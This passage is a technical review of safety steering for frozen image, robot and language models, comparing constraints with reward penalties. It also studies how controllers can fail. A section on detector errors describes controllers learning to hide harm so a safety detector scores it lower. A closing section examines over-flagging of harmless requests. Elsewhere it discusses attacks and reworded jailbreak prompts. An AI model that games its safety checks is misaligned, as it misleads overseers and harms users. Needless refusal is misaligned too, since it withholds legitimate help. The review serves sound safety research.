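The proof for the primal-dual method assumes that the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, and it covers a limit on the average over many plans, so it doesn't guarantee that any single plan meets the limit. The main practical restriction is that the constraint must be written as a formula. This is easy for a speed limit or a round obstacle at a known position, but much harder for "don't break anything". A learned cost could cover such cases.

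### Adding harm to the noise controller

The obvious next step is to combine the two ideas by training a DSRL-style noise controller with a second critic that predicts harm and a limit on how much predicted harm is allowed. Nobody seems to have published one by October 2026, although several papers come close.

Two papers train controllers without a cost for harm. The controller in *UniSteer* (2026) chooses noise for a frozen robot model to maximise expected reward, and also learns from times when a person takes over. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) calls its noise space "safe", meaning only that the actions resemble those in the training data.

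*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) uses explicit constraints but no trained noise controller. Instead, it searches for suitable noise each time the robot plans. The method adjusts a set of noise candidates to reduce violations, keeps those whose next actions satisfy every constraint, and picks the one closest to its original noise. LP-DS maximizes reward while limiting the departure from familiar noise, whereas this method minimizes the departure needed for safety. The search is fast enough for real-time use because the frozen policy turns noise into actions in a single step, but the constraints again have to be formulas.

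*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a safety policy and a critic for use alongside a diffusion policy, but the safety policy produces its own actions, as ReGuard's fallback does. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) has an explicit cost budget, but it appears to optimise the diffusion policy itself.

A trained noise controller with a harm critic would need no formula and no search at each step, but it would have to learn from accidents. That is acceptable in simulation but not on the real robots that DSRL trains on. The controller could also choose only among behaviours that the frozen policy can produce. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, show that if a new obstacle blocks a robot's whole route, small corrections to the path may keep the robot safe but leave it far from its goal. Their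 method first switches to another route that the frozen planner already knows, by changing an input that selects the kind of behaviour, and then corrects any remaining violation. If the demonstrations contained only one route, there may be no other route to switch to, and the robot then needs a fallback from outside the frozen policy.

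## Do constraints outperform reward penalties when they are tested?

Experiments so far have not settled whether constraints outperform reward penalties. When Karnik's group removed the constraint from their image controller, they also removed its only safety signal. Ji's group compared their budget tracker with a penalty that had the same weight for every prompt. A fair test would compare constraints with a carefully designed penalty, such as the one Han and Lee built for their image controller.

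### A controller trained on a weighted reward

Halfway through denoising, an image is still mostly noise, but a program can estimate the finished image by removing all the predicted noise at once. Han and Lee score this estimate with two detectors, one for nudity and one for several kinds of harm. Running both at every step would be slow, so they train a small network, called a probe, to predict the combined score directly from the estimated latent.

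The controller's action a, between 0 and 1, changes the noise prediction as follows:

new prediction = guided prediction − 3 × a × shared part.

The program finds the shared part by comparing two pushes on each element of the latent, one from the user's prompt and one from a description of unsafe content. If both pushes have the same sign, the shared part is the smaller of the two. If they have opposite signs, or if the unsafe push is very small, the shared part is zero.

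In the earlier numerical example, the prompt pushed one element by 0.1 and the guided prediction was 0.95. Suppose the unsafe description pushes the same element by 0.06. At half strength the controller lowers the prediction to 0.95 − 3 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.86, and at full strength to 0.77. Guidance multiplies the prompt's push by 7.5 and the controller subtracts at most three times that push, so the controller cannot cancel more than 40% of the prompt's influence on any element. It also acts at only nine of the 50 steps. These limits protect the picture, but they may also leave the controller too weak to counter some harmful prompts.

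The reward has six parts.

| Part of the reward | When it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probe's unsafe score | At each intervention | 0.1, rising to 1 |
| Squared strength of the intervention | At each intervention | −0.001 |
| Squared distance from the latent without the intervention | At each intervention | −0.05 |
| Aesthetic score of the image | At the end | 1 |
| Unsafe score of the image | At the end | −1 |
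| CLIP similarity to the prompt | At the end | 0.5 |

If an early intervention lowers the unsafe score from 0.7 to 0.4 when the first weight is 0.5, the controller receives a reward of 0.15. The penalty for using full strength is only 0.001, or at most 0.009 over a whole image. Han and Lee partly credit this penalty for their good image quality, but its weight is so small that the distance penalty and the final reward probably matter more.

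The first part of the reward is close to potential-based shaping, with minus the unsafe score as the potential. With a constant weight, a rise in the score and an equal later fall would cancel, but the weight increases over time, so the fall earns more than the rise loses. Suppose the score climbs from 0.1 to 0.6 when the weight is 0.2, then drops back to 0.1 when the weight is 0.9. The controller loses 0.10 and gains 0.45, but would have earned nothing by keeping the score at 0.1 throughout. It can therefore earn more by waiting for danger to appear before removing it. Han and Lee have a good reason to increase the weight, because late estimates resemble the finished image much more closely than early ones. The penalty on the final unsafe score also discourages the controller from waiting too long.

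### What the weighted reward achieved

Han and Lee trained the controller with PPO on 1,400 ordinary photo captions and 1,400 prompts for unsafe images, 200 from each of seven categories such as violence and self-harm. They tested it on 647 other unsafe prompts and on versions that known attack methods had reworded to get past safeguards. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from unsafe content by a fixed rule, SAFREE removes unsafe concepts from the prompt embedding, and UCE edits the model's weights.

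| Method | Unsafe, original prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41% | 49% | 14.43 | 0.33 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 23% | 20% | 18.79 | 0.29 |
| UCE | 23% | 30% | 16.44 | 0.26 |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 17.12 | 0.29 |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 15.76 | 0.30 |

The controller halved the unsafe rate on the original prompts and cut it by almost two thirds on the adversarial ones. Its safety lead over SAFREE is small but statistically significant in paired tests on the unsafe scores for all three Stable Diffusion versions. Its advantage is clearer in image quality. It had the best FID and CLIP similarity of the protected models, although three other methods did better on LPIPS, a measure of visible differences between images. A detector not used in training gave similar unsafe rates (20% and 18%). The controller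 was less effective against attacks during generation but still produced fewer unsafe images than the other methods.

The main table reports an unsafe rate of 21% on the original prompts, but the ablation table reports 19% for what should be the same controller. The rates for the seven categories, weighted by number of prompts, also average 19%. The controller ties with SAFREE if the rate is 21% and does slightly better if it is 19%.

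The next table shows what happened when Han and Lee changed parts of the system. The worst-case score is the highest unsafe score in each random batch of 25 images, averaged across batches, so lower is better.

| Variant | Worst-case score, original prompts | Worst-case score, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.68 | 0.69 | 15.76 | 0.31 |
| No step-wise reward | 0.82 | 0.83 | 15.92 | 0.29 |
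| No final reward | 0.71 | 0.72 | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| Fixed strength of 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 17.21 | 0.28 |

Removing the step-wise reward raised the unsafe rate from 19% to 31% on the original prompts and from 17% to 29% on the adversarial ones. Removing the final reward raised it by two or three percentage points, even though that also removed the penalty for an unsafe finished image. Most of the safety gain therefore depends on frequent feedback. A constrained controller could use the same feedback, so this result doesn't favour penalties over constraints.

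Fixing the strength at 0.5 made the images less safe and lower in quality, which is decent evidence for letting the controller adapt the strength. A stronger fixed setting might have matched the adaptive controller's safety, but it would probably have reduced quality further.

None of the six weights specifies an acceptable unsafe rate. The rate of about one in five resulted from the weights, the limited strength of the action and intervening at every fifth step. When Han and Lee changed only the spacing of interventions, the rate on v1.5 ranged from 17% with an intervention at every step to 34% with one at every sixth. An operator who wanted a rate of at most 10% would have to adjust these settings by trial and error, and might find that no combination achieves it. With a constraint, the operator could specify the target directly, but Han and Lee didn't test one.

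### One score for safety and quality

*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) trains a controller that changes only a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The model writes an answer, and a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores the answer's quality and safety from 0 to 1. If the scores are too low, the controller picks one of 11 ways to revise the instructions, such as adding a summary of earlier attempts, and the model tries again.

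The reward combines both scores:

reward = quality⁶ × safety⁴.

Multiplying the scores prevents high quality from making up for very low safety. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 earns only about 0.07. The reward is zero if any critical safety score falls below a threshold, such as 0.8. Orme and colleagues compare this rule to constrained reinforcement learning because it treats unsafe answers as forbidden.

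But a reward of zero is a limited loss, and the controller is trained to maximise the average reward. Suppose one way of revising the prompt earns 0.9 in 80% of conversations and fails the safety check in the other 20%, while another earns 0.7 every time. Their averages are 0.72 and 0.70, so maximising the average favours the first. A CMDP that limited failures to 5% would rule it out. Above the threshold, the formula also gives quality more weight than safety. Perfect quality with a safety of 0.85 earns 0.52, while perfect safety with a quality of 0.85 earns 0.38.

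A controller that learned which revision method to use raised the average score of four small language models on 600 unsafe prompts from 0.305 to 0.818. Always using the best single method gave 0.807, so most of the gain came from scoring the answer and trying again. Learning which method to use helped on two of the models, but the fixed method scored higher on the other two, by 0.10 on one of them. The controller needed fewer attempts, about 3.7 on average compared with 4.5 to 5.2 for most fixed methods.

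Orme and colleagues have shown that a score combining quality and safety can guide a frozen model, but they didn't compare it with a separate safety budget. In their study, the same evaluator supplies the reward, determines when to stop and produces the reported scores. Because the score combines quality with safety, it also doesn't show how many final answers were unsafe.

### A multiplier for robot models

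Two other papers do compare constraints with penalties, but reach opposite recommendations. Both train the generator's weights, so they test the training objective rather than the steering of a frozen model.

*SafeDojo* (2026) presents a method for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot arm must complete tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate without touching an obstacle. To avoid real collisions during training, the model practises in a learned video simulator. One network rates progress on the task and another predicts the probability of contact at each moment. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2.

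The training algorithm is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each situation, the model makes 16 attempts, and training favours those that score better than the group's average. With a fixed penalty, one would subtract λ × cost from each attempt's reward, then compare the results. The *SafeDojo* researchers object that the outcome depends on a hand-chosen λ and that a high reward can still outweigh a violation. They therefore follow Constrained GRPO, a method that Girgis and colleagues published in 2026. It standardises reward and cost separately, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread, then combines them:

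advantage = standardised reward − η × standardised cost.

Here η is the Lagrange multiplier.

Standardising reward and cost separately keeps the balance between them the same if someone rescales the reward, but it also makes the multiplier's effect depend on how much rewards and costs vary within each group. Suppose η is 0.2 and rewards in a group have a spread of 0.1. If costs have a spread of 0.2, each unit of cost counts as much as 0.2 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.1 units of reward. If costs have a spread of only 0.02, each unit counts as much as 1 unit of reward. The same multiplier is then ten times as strict, even if every attempt in the second group is well within the budget.

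On 16 simulated tasks, *SafeDojo* finished without a collision in 53.25% of trials, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best alternative. With obstacles in new places, the two methods scored about the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, *SafeDojo* succeeded safely in 35 of 50 trials and SafeVLA in 18. But SafeVLA also uses a constraint, so its lower scores are not evidence against penalties. The other methods either had no explicit safety term in training or added a safety filter afterwards.

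The only test of the adaptive multiplier is an ablation on a single task.

| Variant | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multiplier, starting at 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| Same starting weight, no adaptation | 68% | 46% |
| No safety constraint | 40% | 34% |

The large gap between the first and last rows shows that the safety signal helps. Removing it also made the robot complete fewer tasks, because collisions can knock objects over or loosen the robot's grip. Adaptation made almost no difference to safe completion. If each variant had 50 trials, as the rounding suggests, the gap between 48% and 46% is one trial. The version without adaptation completed more tasks overall.

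The starting value of the multiplier mattered far more, even with adaptation switched on.

| Starting multiplier | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The multiplier's starting value matters because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which is too short for the multiplier to find its proper value. The cost can't be negative, so each update lowers the multiplier by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A multiplier that starts at 0.6 is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates. In a short run, it therefore behaves much like a fixed weight that someone has to choose by hand.

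The final predicted cost was 0.101, about half of the budget. At a constrained optimum, unused budget means the multiplier is zero, because there is no reason to give up reward for more safety. Unless the multiplier had reached zero, training had not yet reached that optimum. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the budget on predicted contacts doesn't establish that the robot meets it in use.

The ablation also standardises reward and cost separately, so it doesn't test the ordinary fixed penalty that the researchers criticise, which combines the two before standardising. Their argument against that penalty is reasonable, but their experiments don't show how much it matters.

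### A fixed penalty for language models

By contrast, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed weight in place of the adaptive multiplier that Safe RLHF uses to retrain a language model. It argues that an adaptive multiplier makes training unstable, needs tuning, and guarantees safety only on average over training rounds. The last problem also appeared in the earlier image example, where the average over two rounds was optimal but neither round's policy was.

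Their objective is

expected reward − λ × max(0, expected cost − budget).

Like the best-of-N method from the same paper, the new objective penalizes only cost above the budget. In the three-intervention example with a 10% budget and λ = 5, an ordinary penalty makes the controller always intervene strongly, which gives a quality of 0.5. Under the new objective, strong intervention scores 0.5, mild intervention scores 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the even mix scores 0.7 because its cost exactly equals the budget. The controller therefore chooses the mix, which is the constrained optimum. It does so for any λ above 2, the value that a Lagrange multiplier would reach. Below 2, the penalty is too weak and the controller exceeds the budget.

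*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proves a guarantee for the general case. If rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. If the constrained optimum can have a negative reward, λ must be at least 2R/ε. These thresholds are conservative. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, even the lower one is 100, while a weight of 2 was enough in the example. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find, and it limits the expected cost rather than the cost of each answer.

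People compared the new method's answers with those of Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new method 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the new method 602 times and Safe RLHF 503 times, with 67 ties. On a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the new cost model screened the answers first, and experts checked only those it accepted. The experts confirmed 842 answers from the new method and 714 from Safe RLHF as safe.

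These are meaningful improvements according to human judges, but the new method also uses a different cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from pairs of answers in which one is more harmful than the other. This can raise the harm score of a harmless answer because the other answer is even more harmless. The new cost model learns from 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the new cost model scored 0.91 to 0.96 and the old one only 0.07 to 0.32. For example, the old model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. The better cost model could explain the whole improvement, regardless of the objective. The researchers leave separating the effects of the cost model and the objective to future work.

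They report one comparison of weights within their own system. With a dynamic weight between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all answers fell within the limit, but many became much less helpful. The fixed weight was at least three times as large as the dynamic one, so the test mainly compares a strong penalty with a weak one. If the multiplier could have kept rising while violations continued, it might have gone well above 10.

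In the three-intervention example, a weight of 30 would do no harm, because any value above 2 gives the same best policy. But real training has to estimate the cost from batches of answers, and errors in these estimates don't cancel, because only overestimates are penalized. Suppose the true average cost is exactly at the limit and each estimate is 0.05 too high or too low. Half of the batches then incur a penalty of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 and the other half incur none. The average penalty is 0.75 even though the model meets the limit, and the model can avoid it only by becoming more cautious than necessary. This may be one reason the heavier weight made answers less helpful.

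A threshold penalty doesn't ensure smooth training either. Harm has no effect on the update when the estimated cost is just below the budget, but counts at full weight when the cost is just above it. A policy near the limit can therefore oscillate, much as it can with an adaptive multiplier.

### Whether the two papers disagree

In theory, constraints hardly outperform reward penalties. *SafeDojo* rejects a penalty that applies to all cost and has no stated limit. The penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has a stated limit and applies only to cost above that limit. Both papers aim to maximise reward while keeping cost within a limit, and their objectives lead to the same constrained optimum if the penalty weight is large enough and the cost figures are exact.

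The remaining disagreement is over whether a fixed weight or a multiplier is easier to get right in practice, and neither paper settles it. A fixed weight must be large enough to enforce the budget without making training too cautious, while a multiplier needs a sensible starting value and enough updates to correct it. In the robot ablation, adaptation changed safe completion by about one trial, but removing it also removed the budget, which enters only through the multiplier's update. In the language-model test, the fixed and dynamic weights had very different sizes.

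The results might also differ for frozen generators. A controller like Han and Lee's has limited strength, so it may be unable to meet the budget at any multiplier value. But a small controller takes little compute to train, so it can go through many more updates than a 7-billion-parameter robot model, which would give the multiplier time to settle.

### The missing experiment

None of these four papers tests a controller for a frozen generator by varying only its objective. Han and Lee's system would suit such a test. Every version would use the same Stable Diffusion model, probe, detectors, range of actions, PPO settings and training prompts. The reward would measure image quality and prompt match, and the cost would be 1 for an unsafe finished image and 0 for a safe one, without discounting. The experiment would compare three objectives, with a limit of 10% unsafe images on unsafe prompts.

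| Objective | How training treats harm | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | Subtracts λ × unsafe rate | λ |
| Threshold penalty | Subtracts λ × any excess above 10% | λ |
| Learned multiplier | Raises the weight above 10% and lowers it below | Starting weight and step size |

All three versions need step-wise feedback, since the ablation showed how much it helps. To keep this feedback from changing the objective, the researchers could turn it into proper potential-based shaping, with a constant weight and a potential of zero at the end. They should also run the controller at full strength throughout to see whether it can reach 10%.

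Each objective should get the same number of training runs for tuning. Researchers should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, using a detector not used in training. They should also repeat the chosen settings with several random seeds, because a multiplier that meets the budget in one run may miss it in the next.

Constraints and penalties have to be compared at equal safety. If one controller produces 10% unsafe images and another 20%, a difference in FID doesn't show which objective is better, since the second controller gives up less quality for safety. With one image for each of Han and Lee's 647 test prompts, a measured unsafe rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Generating several images per prompt would narrow this margin, but generating the same number of images from new prompts would narrow it more.

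On the original task, a well-tuned ordinary penalty may do as well as the multiplier if some weight produces an unsafe rate close to 10%. The main practical argument for a constraint is that it adjusts when conditions change, and a second round could test this. The researchers would rescale the quality score, use a riskier mix of prompts or switch to another version of Stable Diffusion, then retrain all three controllers without retuning their settings. They would measure how far each unsafe rate moves from 10% and how much quality each controller loses.

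This would be a modest project. Han and Lee trained each controller on 20,000 generated images, and their system takes about two seconds per image. If training runs at that speed, training one controller would take about 11 hours, and twenty runs for each of the three objectives would take about four weeks on a single graphics card.

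## How much do the reported safety results prove?

Even a fair comparison of constraints and penalties would depend on how outputs are classified as safe or unsafe. Most of these studies use another program to classify them. If the same program also supplied the training signal, a low unsafe rate shows that the controller learned to produce outputs the program classifies as safe. Showing that the outputs are actually safe requires other evidence.

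### Training signals and judges

The table compares the main studies of frozen generators. Han and Lee's detectors are NudeNet, which flags nudity, and OpenAI's moderation service, which covers several kinds of harm. Q16 is a separate classifier for inappropriate images.

| Study | Training signal | Judge | Independent? | Test inputs | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADS | Guidance norm | SSCD copy detector | Yes | 500 memorised prompts (430 used in training), 3,000 from MemBench | Mainly Stable Diffusion v1.4 (2022, about 1B parameters) |
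| Han and Lee | NudeNet and OpenAI moderation | The same two, plus Q16 | Only Q16 | 647 new unsafe prompts and reworded versions | Stable Diffusion v1.5 to v3.0 (2022–24, from about 1B) |
| BRT-Align | Offensive-language classifier | The same classifier | No | BeaverTails and two unfamiliar datasets | Five models (2023–25, 1.5B to 20B) |
| InferenceGuard | Learned cost and reward models | The same cost model | No | PKU-SafeRLHF | Two 7B models built on LLaMA (2023) |
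| LARA | Its own cost and reward models | Its own cost model for the budget, other models for comparisons | Partly | 1,024 BeaverTails prompts | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B (2024) |
| ReGuard | Distances and prices from a simulator | Outcomes in the same simulator | No, but the measurements are exact | The driving course used in training, eight shopping carts | Llama models from 1B (2024) |

RADS has the most convincing safety measure, the SSCD score. If its controller had merely lowered the guidance norm while still copying, that score would have stayed high.

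The safety evidence for LARA is mixed. Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost stays within the budget, including on Llama-3.1-8B, but they measure cost with the same model that selected the answers. The comparison with other methods is better evidence because separate models judged it, although those models were trained on the same family of safety data and may make the same errors as the cost model.

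A judge can also measure the wrong thing. UltraSafety consists of harmful instructions designed to get past a model's safeguards, yet BRT-Align's classifier rated only 4.05% of Llama2-7b's answers to them as offensive, and 0.40% of gpt-oss-20b's. Refusals may explain the second figure, but they are less likely to explain the first, because Karnik and Bansal used the base version of Llama2-7b, which has no safety training. A polite explanation of how to build a weapon contains no insults, so this classifier would probably accept it. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harm goes beyond offensive language, and reply that their method works with any classifier. The procedure does allow any classifier, but they tested it with only one.

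Han and Lee cover more kinds of harm, but their test is more lenient towards violence than its 0.5 threshold suggests. They count an image as unsafe if the weighted average of its NudeNet and moderation scores is above 0.5. If NudeNet has a weight of 0.3, a violent image without nudity needs a moderation score above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, to count as unsafe. Q16 doesn't use this average and gave similar overall rates, which is some reassurance.

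The generators are mostly old and small. They often produce harmful outputs, which makes a reduction easy to measure. For a newer model that fails once in 10,000 requests, training the safety critic and testing the controller would take far more samples.

### What a detector misses

Suppose that 40% of a generator's outputs are unsafe and a detector misses a tenth of them. A controller that removes everything the detector finds leaves 4% of outputs unsafe, but the rate measured with that detector is zero. A second detector can reveal the remaining unsafe outputs only if it misses different ones. If it also misses a tenth, it will flag 3.6% of outputs when its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, and none when both miss the same outputs.

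Such errors matter much more for an unsafe rate near zero than for a large reduction. In Han and Lee's main test, the measured unsafe rate fell from 41% to 21%. Suppose their detectors miss 10% of unsafe images and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. The true rates are then about 42% and 19%, so the real improvement is slightly larger than the measured one. The improvement would be entirely false only if steering raised the share of unsafe images the detectors miss from 10% to 57%. InferenceGuard's 100% safety rate on Beaver-7B-v3 is less reliable, because any remaining harmful answers are ones the cost model scored as safe.

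Steering can increase the share of unsafe outputs that the detector misses, because training rewards any change that lowers the detector's score, including changes that hide the harm without removing it. If a tenth of the corrections in the 40% example only hide the harm, another 3.6% of outputs stay unsafe. The true unsafe rate is then 7.6%, while the measured rate is still zero.

This is a form of over-optimisation, in which a learned score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

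Han and Lee measured a related effect in their own system. They trained their probe, the small network that predicts the detectors' score during denoising, on images made without steering. They then checked how often it missed states that the detectors rated unsafe, first with the trained controller running and then under three attacks that alter the latent.

| Condition | Unsafe states missed by the probe | Unsafe images according to Q16 |
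|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4% | – |
| Trained controller | 6% | – |
| Attack on the image | 9% | 28% |
| Attack that also targets the probe | 13% | 31% |
| Attack that allows for both probe and controller | 17% | 35% |

Training the controller raised the miss rate from 4% to 6%, and a deliberate search for weaknesses raised it to 17%. The increase from training may have been small partly because the controller can't move the image far enough to find many of the probe's errors. A stronger controller might find more. These figures compare the probe with the detectors, so they leave out harm that the detectors miss.

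For methods that choose among candidates, the danger grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 1% of a frozen model's answers to some prompt are harmful in a way that the cost model misses. These answers do what the user asked, so the reward model may well score them highest. Best-of-N then returns one whenever the candidates include one:

| Candidates | Chance of returning a harmful answer |
|---|---|
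| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 128 | 72% |
| 200 | 87% |

This is the worst case. If the undetected answers score no better than harmless ones, and the cost model accepts 40% of all answers, the chance is only about 2.5%, regardless of the number of candidates. Chittepu and colleagues mention over-optimisation as one reason ordinary fine-tuning penalises movement away from the original model, and their own objective includes the same penalty. But best-of-N always takes the top-scoring candidate, so only the number of candidates limits how far it moves from the original model.

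Human raters could check the cost model directly by reading answers that it accepted. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* did this for a retrained model, and experts rejected some of the accepted answers. The same check on InferenceGuard's output would give better evidence of its safety than more tests with its own cost model.

### Errors inside the constraint

Detector error can also change what the controller learns. RADS uses a guidance norm above 9 to mark the failure set. This threshold classified 89.5% of samples correctly, which means 21 errors among 100 copies and 100 original images.

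The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the 21 errors are copies with a low norm and how many are original images with a high norm. If all 21 are copies, the constraint treats about a fifth of copying as safe, and even a controller that met it with probability one could keep producing those copies. If all 21 are original images, the controller has to change pictures that copied nothing. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help much, since the best one Karnik and colleagues found, 8.61, was correct for 89.77% of samples. A lower threshold would catch more copies but also flag more original images.

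Steering may also change the accuracy. The researchers chose the threshold using images made without steering, but during training the norm depends on the prompt embedding, which the controller alters. The large fall in SSCD scores suggests that a low norm still usually means less copying, which could not be checked without a second measure like SSCD.

### How many independent tests there were

A controller that never fails in a test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If none of 700 samples fail, that limit is about 0.43%.

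But 700 images may come from 70 prompts with ten starting noises each. If all ten images from a prompt always succeed or fail together, there are only 70 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 4.3%. If they agree only partly, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 700 images are equivalent to about 127 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 2.4%.

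Karnik and colleagues' held-out test has this design, with 70 prompts and ten noises. Agreement between noises is a real concern with memorised prompts. The test also measured only how similar the ten images were to each other, which can miss occasional copying. If three of the ten images are copies, only three of the 45 pairs consist of two copies. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and all others 0.1, the average is 0.15, close to the 0.136 that RADS achieved. The result shows that the model no longer makes the same picture every time, but some copies could remain. MemBench is better evidence on unfamiliar prompts because its original images are known.

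The number of failures before steering also matters. UltraSafety has 3,000 prompts, so if Karnik and Bansal used all of them, gpt-oss-20b gave only about 12 offensive answers. If their average weights the three datasets equally, these 12 answers determine a third of that model's published safety rate, and a different result on one of them changes the rate by almost three percentage points. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result varies between controllers, but it doesn't add any prompts.

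The March version of the RADS paper calls its CLIP similarity of 0.292 comparable to the original model's 0.313 because the standard deviations overlap. But a standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, and an average over many prompts is much more precise than a single result. If the published deviations are across the 500 prompts, the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.002, a tenth of the gap. The drop in similarity is therefore real, even if it is small enough to accept.

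### New inputs and attacks

A controller can meet its limit on unsafe outputs in training and exceed it in use because the prompts change. Suppose 2% of its outputs are unsafe on routine prompts and 20% on risky ones. If 10% of prompts are risky, the overall rate is 3.8%, within a limit of 4%. If 30% are risky, the rate rises to 7.4%, though the controller hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their calibration may suffer from this kind of mismatch between training and use. They suggest a more cautious multiplier, but have no theoretical analysis of how much protection it gives.

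This risk is easier to judge when results are reported separately for each kind of prompt. With Han and Lee's controller on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the unsafe rate ranged from 15% for prompts about illegal activity to 23% for shocking content, so no mixture of their seven categories could raise the rate on similar prompts above 23%. The range was wider for reworded prompts, from 12% for sexual content to 25% for shocking content.

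It is harder to predict what happens when generation reaches states that training didn't cover. Han and Lee tested this on 200 prompts with an attack during denoising. Generation starts from a harmless prompt. At a chosen moment, the attacker switches to a matching prompt for a sexual image and adds a small disturbance to the latent, optimised to make the final image unsafe. The table gives the share of images flagged as unsafe by the detectors used in training.

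| Method | No attack | 35 steps left | 25 steps left | 15 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| UCE | 23% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Han and Lee | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |

The learned controller withstood early attacks far better than the other methods. It checks the image repeatedly, which gives it several chances to react. When an attack came with 15 steps left, however, it could intervene at most three more times, and almost half of the images were unsafe. Safety rates can therefore be much lower in unfamiliar conditions than on ordinary prompts.

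The attack is somewhat artificial as a security test, because anyone who can change the latent during generation probably controls the software and could switch the controller off. Attacks through the prompt are more realistic for a hosted service, and under those the controller's unsafe rate stayed at 17%. Ji and colleagues do not aim to address attacks, so InferenceGuard's safety rates apply to the ordinary prompts in a safety dataset and are weak evidence of how it handles users who try to defeat it.

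### Needless intervention

A controller can look safe because it interferes with everything. For example, when Karnik and Bansal tested SaP as a monitor, it flagged nearly every answer. To detect this problem, researchers have to test harmless requests too and report those results separately.

Suppose 1% of Llama2-7b's answers in ordinary use are offensive, and BRT-Align's monitor, which is trained with reinforcement learning, is as accurate as it was in the test. Out of every 1,000 answers, the monitor will then flag about 10 offensive ones and about 250 inoffensive ones. Training contributed to these false alarms by giving unsafe examples extra weight, which was 2 for Llama2-7b but 16 for Falcon-7B and 32 for gpt-oss-20b.

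How much this matters depends on how much damage each intervention does. Across all prompts, steering lowered Llama2-7b's average coherence from 0.617 to 0.605. About 10% of its answers were offensive without steering, and steering seems to have lowered their coherence by about 0.08, which accounts for two thirds of the total loss. So the false alarms apparently did little damage by this measure. Qwen2-1.5B's average fell further, from 0.545 to 0.518, and by the same estimate its offensive answers account for less than a third of the loss. The rest must come from answers that were already inoffensive. The filter used a higher threshold on this model (0.3 instead of 0), so it intervened sooner. These estimates are rough, because the figures for all prompts come from one training run and coherence measures only how similar the answer is to the prompt.

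RADS intervenes in every image, so it matters how much it changes ordinary ones. Karnik and colleagues tested only memorised prompts in the March version of their paper. The revised version added 1,000 ordinary captions, and steering changed the scores on these only slightly. Han and Lee's test set includes 647 ordinary captions, but their quality table doesn't separate these from the unsafe prompts. Their controller also always intervenes to some degree, because it samples the strength of its intervention from a probability distribution between 0 and 1 that excludes zero. The effect on a harmless prompt may still be tiny, because the controller subtracts only what the prompt shares with unsafe content.

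Pandya and Bland report the most direct result, that the agent guardrail ReGuard accepted 99% of safe driving actions. Einbinder and colleagues go further by setting their filter's threshold to limit how often it changes answers that were already safe.

Average helpfulness on BeaverTails can't show whether LARA withholds good answers to harmless questions, because the dataset concentrates on harmful topics. LARA might have this problem. Chittepu and colleagues train its cost model on pairs of answers in which one is more harmful than the other, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes an older cost model's false alarms on the harmless questions in XSTest to similar training. Running LARA on those questions would be an easy way to check.
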